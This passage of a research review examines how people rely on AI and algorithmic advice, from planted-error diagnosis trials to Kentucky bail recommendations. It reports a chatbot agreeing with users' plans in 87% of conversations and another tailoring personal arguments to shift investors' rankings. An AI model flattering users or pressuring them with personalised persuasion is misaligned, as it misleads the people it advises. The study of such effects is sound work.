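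Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

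The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the fall in those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

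The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice. It does not show that the physicians did worse than they would have alone. It also does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have a similar effect. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result will also make more mistakes, but nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories. If they are right, the trial shows that wrong information is harmful but provides little evidence about how people treat AI.

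Researchers could settle this objection by giving doctors the same wrong advice and attributing it to different sources. They would tell one group that the advice came from an AI, another that it came from a colleague and a third that it came from a reference book, and state the same accuracy for each source. If the advice did more harm when attributed to an AI than to either of the other sources, the objection would fail. Adding a group without ChatGPT would not settle it, because false information from any source could push doctors below their unaided accuracy.

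The closest existing evidence favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections. Some believed it was an AI's prediction, and others believed it was the result of a familiar urine dipstick test. The signal was equally accurate in both cases. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it, much like the radiologists described earlier who underused AI.

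This objection is limited, however, because people might rely too much on advice from every source, and comparing sources would not detect that without the fuller test for over-reliance described earlier. Qazi and colleagues' result could reflect over-reliance, but it could also reflect doctors sensibly trusting a generally good source that happened to be wrong in three cases.

### Errors that the AI made by itself

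*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians in Madrid and simulated patients run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 140 of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the physician did not see its suggestions. The researchers did not plant errors in the suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

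This design shows how often physicians make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's main suggestion. The percentages for correct suggestions are calculated from the published counts.

| | AI's suggestions hidden | AI's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
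| Suggestion was wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. Physicians who never saw it did so 40% of the time, presumably because the symptoms that misled the AI also misled them. A study without this control group could attribute the full 57% to the AI's influence. The difference between the groups was about 16 points. After adjustment it was 17 points, which could still be due to chance (P = .09).

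Some researchers count any answer that matches an AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of residents who assess breast images, uses this rule. The rule would also count matching answers from the physicians in Madrid, who could not see the AI's suggestions.

The same problem affects comparisons between cases where an AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool gave the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. If the cases the tool got wrong were also harder for people, part of the gap would have existed without the tool.

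In the copilot trial, seeing the AI's suggestions raised physicians' agreement with them by about as much when they were wrong as when they were right, so there is little sign that the physicians could tell wrong suggestions from right ones. They still benefited, because the AI was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. However, the physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, so the benefit might be smaller in a real clinic.

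A larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, did find that wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were at baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites this result. Together with the aneurysm study, it suggests that bad advice can do harm rather than just fail to help.

### Doctors who could have learned that the AI was wrong

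In most of these experiments, nobody tells the participants whether their answers are right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave 105 doctors feedback after every decision. The doctors were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to the drug. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

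The labels were uninformative, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the label. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the labels were again uninformative and the drug had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

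| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues had no group without AI labels, so they could not measure how well doctors would have learned on their own. The difference between the two columns is still an effect of the labels, because the patients did not differ in any other way. The labels led doctors to withhold the effective drug from patients it would have helped.

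The doctors may have been reasonable to keep believing the labels. In the first experiment, each doctor treated an average of about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates can easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, so the feedback was weak evidence against an AI that the doctors had no special reason to doubt. Vinas and colleagues concede that deference may have been appropriate, since the disease was unfamiliar and doctors learn to follow established classifications.

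The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, but the AI may not have caused it. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The doctors' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which also suggests that some doctors may have reported how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered untreated.

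In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability detectably affected how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in AI might therefore learn little about who would follow a wrong label.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment of this kind comes from national security research, though its participants were members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by checking features such as the shape of the wings and tail, which is a task for fairly junior military staff.

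After five practice rounds with feedback, participants faced ten timed rounds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance would rise and then fall with experience of AI. People who know nothing about a technology may distrust it, while people who know a little may overestimate how well they understand it. As predicted, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice rose from 19% for people least familiar with AI to 29% in the middle of the scale, then fell to 22% at the top. It also rose and then fell with hands-on experience and factual knowledge, though the rises were smaller.

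Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data at the upper end of the knowledge scale. Because the estimates come from a curve that can bend only once, they also cannot show precisely where reliance starts to fall.

Participants answered before they saw the advice, so the experiment measured their unaided answers. But the switching rate counts switches to both right and wrong advice, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing will be right just as often, on average, if they accept even a random recommendation, and they have good reason to accept one from a system described as thoroughly tested. The experiment links experience with AI to reliance, but it does not show that people in the middle of the scale relied on AI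 too much.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

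The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, neither of which predicted the error. They suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

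Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The number of trials used for these figures is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they probably include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. This makes the figures less informative about how often people reject correct advice.

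The cadets did respond more than the public to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched almost equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, which further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point.

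### When expertise helps

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice on radiologists in both image-reading studies, but even very experienced mammogram readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Experience gave stronger protection in a study of skin conditions described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Nearly 800 people received diagnoses from an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Primary care physicians stayed about equally accurate when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to it more, and laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when a wrong diagnosis came with an explanation written by a language model.

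Orson Xu, who led the study, attributes the difference to how people use an explanation. An experienced doctor can check it against what they already know, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence. The protection weakened, and physicians deferred to the AI more, when they saw its answer before forming their own.

Xu's account would also explain why expertise did not help in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of that experiment. The disease and the drug were fictional, so the doctors had no relevant knowledge to check the labels against. A medical degree may offer little protection when a doctor uses AI outside their field.

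Experts also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced that improvement. In the copilot trial, the physicians who did worst without the AI improved by about 35 percentage points with it, while the best improved by no measurable amount. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked physicians by their unaided results, and some of those at the bottom would have done better next time anyway.

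An expert who resists wrong advice has not necessarily learned when to trust the AI. In the aneurysm study, false findings did not change the very experienced readers' ratings, but the result would have been the same if those readers had ignored the AI. To tell whether experts are evaluating the advice or ignoring it, researchers have to check whether the same people accept the AI's advice when it is right.

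### How much carries over to practice

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough wrong advice to measure its effect. The resulting error rates are often far higher than those of systems in clinical use.

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | Was unaided accuracy measured? | What it shows about wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 test cases | No | Harm compared with right advice |
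| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 10 of 20 scans | Yes | Harm compared with no advice, for inexperienced readers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | No | Harm compared with mostly right advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations, none planted | Yes | Possible over-reliance, not conclusive |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels carried no information | No | Labels changed treatment |
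| Horowitz and Kahn | About half | Yes | Advice changed answers; over-reliance unclear |

An AI's error rate can determine whether it seems to help or harm. In the study of skin conditions, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points and people respond in the same way at every error rate, an AI that is wrong half of the time lowers accuracy by 4 points overall, while one that is wrong 10% of the time raises it by almost 10 points. The two effects would balance at an error rate of about 38%.

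People probably respond differently at different error rates, however. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A radiologist who has seen a tool succeed 500 times may check its next suggestion less carefully than one who has noticed three mistakes in an hour. Experiments with many errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm while underestimating how likely people are to follow any one wrong suggestion.

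Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to a case that most doctors would otherwise get right, so the suggestion can do a lot of harm. Real AI errors may fall more often on cases that doctors also find difficult, as they seem to have done in the copilot trial. A doctor who follows the AI in such a case might have made a mistake anyway.

Trials without planted errors can reveal the opposite problem, professionals relying too little on AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would probably have done better if they had used more of its advice, though the trial did not establish why they didn't. A trial with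 errors in half of the cases would have been unlikely to reveal this missed benefit.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. Some of the radiologists may still have followed wrong advice, as radiologists did in laboratory experiments, but any resulting harm was too small to cancel the gain in detection.

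Newer trials still use unrealistically high error rates. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up that tested warnings with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again planted errors in three of six cases. As models improve, that rate becomes even less like what doctors see at work, and a realistic trial needs many more cases. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor would have to read 600 cases to see the 12 wrong suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40.

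## Experiments that compare felt influence with measured influence

To find out whether people know how much advice influences them, researchers record a person's judgement before and after the advice and ask the person how much the advice mattered. The change between the two judgements is the measured influence, and the person's answer is the felt influence.

Felt influence and measured influence are in different units. If someone's estimate moved by 8 percentage points and they rate the influence at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, nobody can say whether 5 is too low. Researchers therefore compare two sources of advice, or two groups of people, and check whether felt influence is higher where measured influence is higher. A mismatch would be evidence of unrecognised reliance, but it would not establish that people are naive about recommendation dependence.

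### Judging faces and moving dots

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Each answer was correct half of the time. An initial group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an algorithm on these people's answers, and it exaggerated their slight bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

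Another 50 people did the task alone and then with the algorithm. In each round with the algorithm, they answered first, saw its answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the rounds in which it disagreed with them. Their first answers also became more biased, going from 49.9% "more sad" when they worked alone to 61.4% by the last block of rounds with the algorithm. People who saw another participant's answers instead of the algorithm's switched in only 11.3% of disagreements, and their first answers did not detectably change.

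Much of the difference in switching came from the label. People switched in 31.8% of disagreements when they saw human answers labelled as an AI's, and in 16.8% when they saw the AI's answers labelled as a human's. In the aircraft experiments the label made little difference, perhaps because those participants were also told how well tested the adviser was.

Glickman and Sharot asked about felt influence only in a second task, with 120 people. Participants saw 100 moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage moving to the right. They did this alone for 30 rounds and then for 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers that were 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants saw the algorithm's answer only after giving their own estimate, so any effect on their estimates had to come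 from earlier rounds.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. Yet Glickman and Sharot calculated that the biased algorithm had increased participants' bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect.

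The data do not fully support that conclusion. With the biased algorithm, participants' estimates rose from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. Their typical error when working alone was 15 points, so a shift of 2 points would have been hard to notice. Participants rated the biased algorithm's influence lower than the accurate one's, but they did not deny that it had influenced them. Whether the two influences were equal depends on how one converts a change in bias and a change in accuracy to a common scale.

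The question was also ambiguous, because in each round participants had also chosen how much weight to give the algorithm's answer in a joint response. Someone who gave the accurate algorithm more weight could truthfully report that it had influenced their responses more, even if their own estimates had moved by the same amount with both algorithms.

### AI summaries of product reviews

The term "unrecognised reliance" comes from Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, who studied the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon displays. Their 278 American participants considered four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product they went through three stages:

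1. They read the product description.
2. They read either an AI summary or four customer reviews.
3. They read whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants rated the product and their willingness to buy it, both on five-point scales. The change in a rating immediately after the summary or the reviews was that source's measured influence. Each source could be positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

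According to the published estimates, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. Reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary was the stronger influence in about 27–28%. Participants had some insight, since in about two thirds of cases they gave the higher rank to the source that had influenced them more. Most of their errors underestimated the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and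 in about 5% they made the opposite error.

These percentages are not quite consistent. If participants ranked the summary too low in 28% of cases and correctly ranked it above the reviews in about 10%, the summary must have been the stronger influence in nearly 40% of cases. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since about half of the ratings did not change after a summary. "Twice as often" is therefore only approximate.

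Helpfulness also differs from influence. Suppose a glowing summary raises a shopper's rating from 3 to 5, and critical reviews then lower it to 4. The summary moved the rating more, but the shopper may reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they corrected a false impression. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The stakes were also low, because participants only imagined buying the product for a friend and their pay did not depend on their choices. People might rely less on a summary, or pay more attention to its influence, if they were spending their own money. Some of the summaries were also more one-sided than those shoppers usually see, because the researchers had produced them by reversing every judgement in a real summary.

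### Noticing an influence and moving anyway

People may follow advice because they do not notice its influence, or they may notice it and fail to resist it. Telling people that advice influences them gives new information only to those who had not noticed.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a case in which people did notice. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in stocks to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Afterwards, the participants ranked the companies again. For half the participants, the chatbot related its arguments to the person's values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. It used the same facts about the companies for everyone.

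With these personal arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Felt influence also rose, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a 1-to-7 scale. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change, so a company that monitored only these ratings would have missed the effect.

Less experienced investors also reported more influence than experienced ones (5.14 compared with 4.29). More of them changed their ranking (52.0% compared with 38.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. In both comparisons, the group that changed more also reported more influence, which is evidence against the idea that people are generally unable to notice when they are influenced.

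A third comparison from the same experiment is less clear. Participants who initially disagreed most with the chatbot moved furthest towards its ranking, but they did not report detectably more influence than those who had disagreed less. Those who moved furthest may not have recognised how much they relied on the chatbot. However, people who already agreed with it could not move closer to its ranking, and they may reasonably have felt that it influenced them by strengthening their view.

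Rahman and colleagues argue that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it, but their participants had little reason to resist. The three companies were comparable investments, the chatbot's facts were accurate, and no money was at stake. Someone who finds an argument relevant, changes their mind and says so may have noticed the influence and accepted it. To show that people fail to resist influence, researchers need to test them with advice they have good reason to reject.

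In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample, in which 60% of the cells were one colour and 40% the other. In the third experiment, 99 people misclassified about 7% of these samples when they first worked alone, and about 37% when they then received the AI's advice. They had learned the correct rule and could see the evidence, so following the AI was an error.

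In that experiment, 80.7% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Even if the other 19.3% had followed every wrong answer, they could account for only about 19 of the 37 percentage points, so people who noticed mistakes must have made many of the errors. But the researchers asked only at the end, so some participants may have noticed late. In the second experiment, 58% of those with the AI noticed mistakes and the error rate was 35%, so the people who noticed none could have made all the errors.

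A second group in the third experiment worked with the AI first and then alone. When alone, they still misclassified 33% of these samples. Noticing that an AI makes mistakes in general may not help people recognise which of their own habits they learned from it.

### Advice that feels convincing but changes nothing

People can also feel more influenced than they were. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers, and the researchers carried out the winners' decisions with real money.

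Participants rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, a large difference. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds, but not one as large as the gap in ratings.

The content of the advice may explain the difference between felt and measured influence. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was almost the same for the AI (£36.70) and humans (£35.90). But the AI endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may find advice convincing because it agrees with them, but such advice gives them no reason to change their decision.

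### Confidence after wrong advice

Advice can also change how sure people are of their answers and whether they answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

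In the first two experiments, participants who could not consult the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could. The next three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The fourth and fifth experiments reminded them of the payments before every question, and the fifth also showed the AI's answer automatically.

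| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", AI on request | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", AI on request, with reminders | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", AI shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, AI on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, AI on request, with reminders | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, AI shown automatically | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
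| Average confidence (0–100), AI on request | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

Across these three experiments, access to the AI reduced accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. It also raised confidence to about two and a half times its level without the AI, or nearly double when money was at stake. People working alone were, on average, about as confident as they were accurate. People who had the AI and no money at stake had an average confidence of 75.9 but were right 10% of the time.

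Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next. They also gave more correct answers when they had the AI. "I don't know" answers became slightly more common in the two experiments with reminders, but were still far less common than without the AI.

Under these payments, answering earns more on average than not answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is 73% sure should answer. This suggests that people mainly misjudged how likely they were to be right, and were not simply unwilling to admit ignorance.

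Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know this, and nobody told them after each answer whether they were right. Someone who has found AI reliable elsewhere has some reason to trust it on a film question. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly.

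People consulted the AI less when they were paid for accuracy, which is better evidence that they had relied on it too readily. If they had believed that the AI knew the answers, they should have consulted it at least as often when paid. The drop suggests that some had been using it to save effort or had doubts they did not act on. Some may also have looked the answers up elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this.

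Higher confidence after advice can be justified. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants also became more confident after talking to a chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann interpret this as a sign that the participants had learned something useful. Confidence is a problem when it rises more than accuracy, so researchers have to measure both.

### Forecasting one's own use of AI

People who are naive about recommendation dependence wrongly predict how they will respond to advice. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a related prediction, about whether people will use AI at all. Its three studies had 2,691 participants and used simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist.

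One group was asked whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and they chose AI 33% of the time. A different group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47% of the time. The gap was wider for the easier tasks, where the figures were 20% and 38%. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5 seconds. On the easier tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower, partly because typing or pasting the question took time.

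Using AI did not correct the error. People who had done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that the later tasks would be faster without it.

Yu and colleagues cannot show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour, because one group made the forecasts and another did the tasks. The first group also stated preferences, which are not quite predictions, without the temptation of a chatbot in front of them. The comparison shows that average use exceeds the average stated preference, but it does not measure how far people will follow advice once they have it.

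Professionals can misjudge AI's benefits too. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI assistance slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools. They also misjudged speed, and a developer could be wrong about that while knowing exactly which of the AI's suggestions had changed their code.

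### What people cannot observe about themselves

To report an influence accurately, people would have to know what they would have decided without the advice. They can remember their first answer if they gave one, but they cannot observe how they would have judged the next case without ever seeing the AI. This may be why Rahman's investors, who saw their first ranking beside the chatbot's, reported influence more accurately than people whose estimates of moving dots had shifted by two points.

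People may use a plausible theory to judge what influenced them. Participants in the dot experiment could have reasoned that an accurate algorithm must have influenced them more than an inaccurate one. One shopper in Wang's study wrote, "I listen to people over AI", and someone who sees themselves that way may rank the reviews as the biggest influence without checking what changed their mind.

Self-reports also cannot show whether a recommendation influenced a judge through its information or through fear of blame. To test whether judges recognize how much they depend on recommendations, researchers could give the same judges the same risk information with and without a recommended action, and ask them beforehand how often they would go against each form.

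Suppose an algorithm's message to a judge either gives only the risk or also names an action. The judge expects to go against the algorithm in 40 of 100 disagreements with either form. They actually do so in 40 when the message gives only the risk, but in 20 when it also names an action. Naming an action therefore halved how often the judge went against the algorithm, which the judge did not expect.

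## Records of courts, agencies and police that use recommendations

Kentucky's bail judges already had access to an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk when a 2011 law added a recommended action for most defendants. The change allowed an approximate comparison, in real courts, between a prediction alone and a prediction with a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the court records to estimate how much the recommendation itself changed decisions.

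### Adding a recommendation to a prediction

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant, such as questions on missed court dates and earlier convictions. The answers gave a score from 0 to 24. The officer then phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. The judge could learn whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but was not told the score.

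Starting June 8, 2011, state law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how the scores were calculated. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be a few words such as "flight risk."

About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, yet before the reform judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient than they had been. To match their existing practice, the recommendation would have needed to cover only scores below 4 instead of 14.

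Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. One of the two research designs, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. They received no recommendation before or after the reform, so any change in how judges treated them reflects whatever else was happening in the courts. Albright subtracts that change from the change for everyone else. By this method, the reform raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, which is an increase of about half. (The detailed estimates are 16 or 17 points.)

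The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose from 60% by 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored 0, and from 18% by 10.1 percentage points for those who scored 13. Judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

The other design, differences-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are about as risky as those with 14, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. After the reform, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap has other causes, because the label changes from "high" to "moderate" at the same line and defendants just above it more often have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage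 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

| Gap in the share without money bail, in percentage points | Before the reform | After the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (label and recommendation change) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
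| Between low and moderate risk (only the label changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who were considering the prediction for the first time. Albright estimates how often judges had ignored it by using the line between low and moderate risk, because the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label produced a gap of 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points when all judges had to consider it. If the judges who had ignored it responded like the others, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

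Let L be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". One fifth of L is then wrongly included in the 6.2 points, so

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The earlier gap of 6.5 points consists of 80% of L plus the effect of felony convictions. Since felony convictions should only make judges stricter, L can be at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1. This puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases.

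The range does not allow for chance variation, and the data from before the reform cover less than three months. If judges really used the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would give an effect between about zero and 6.2 points.

Albright also makes a simpler check that does not depend on this calculation. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no points, so a judge could see that they were low-risk without hearing the label. They made up 7% of cases. The share of them without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The prediction gave judges almost no new information about these defendants, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large increase.

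### Blame, and the explanations that remain

Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation would have changed nothing if it had worked only by informing judges, because it followed directly from a risk level they could already learn. Albright proposes that it instead made mistaken releases less damaging for judges. If a defendant committed a crime while free, the judge could point out that the state had recommended leniency.

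In the model of extra losses, people fear blame for mistakes they make against advice, whereas in Kentucky the advice protected judges who followed it. Both affect decisions in a similar way. Suppose a mistaken release normally feels three times as bad to a judge as a mistaken detention, and a recommendation to release reduces this to twice as bad. The judge will then accept a risk of up to 33% instead of 25%.

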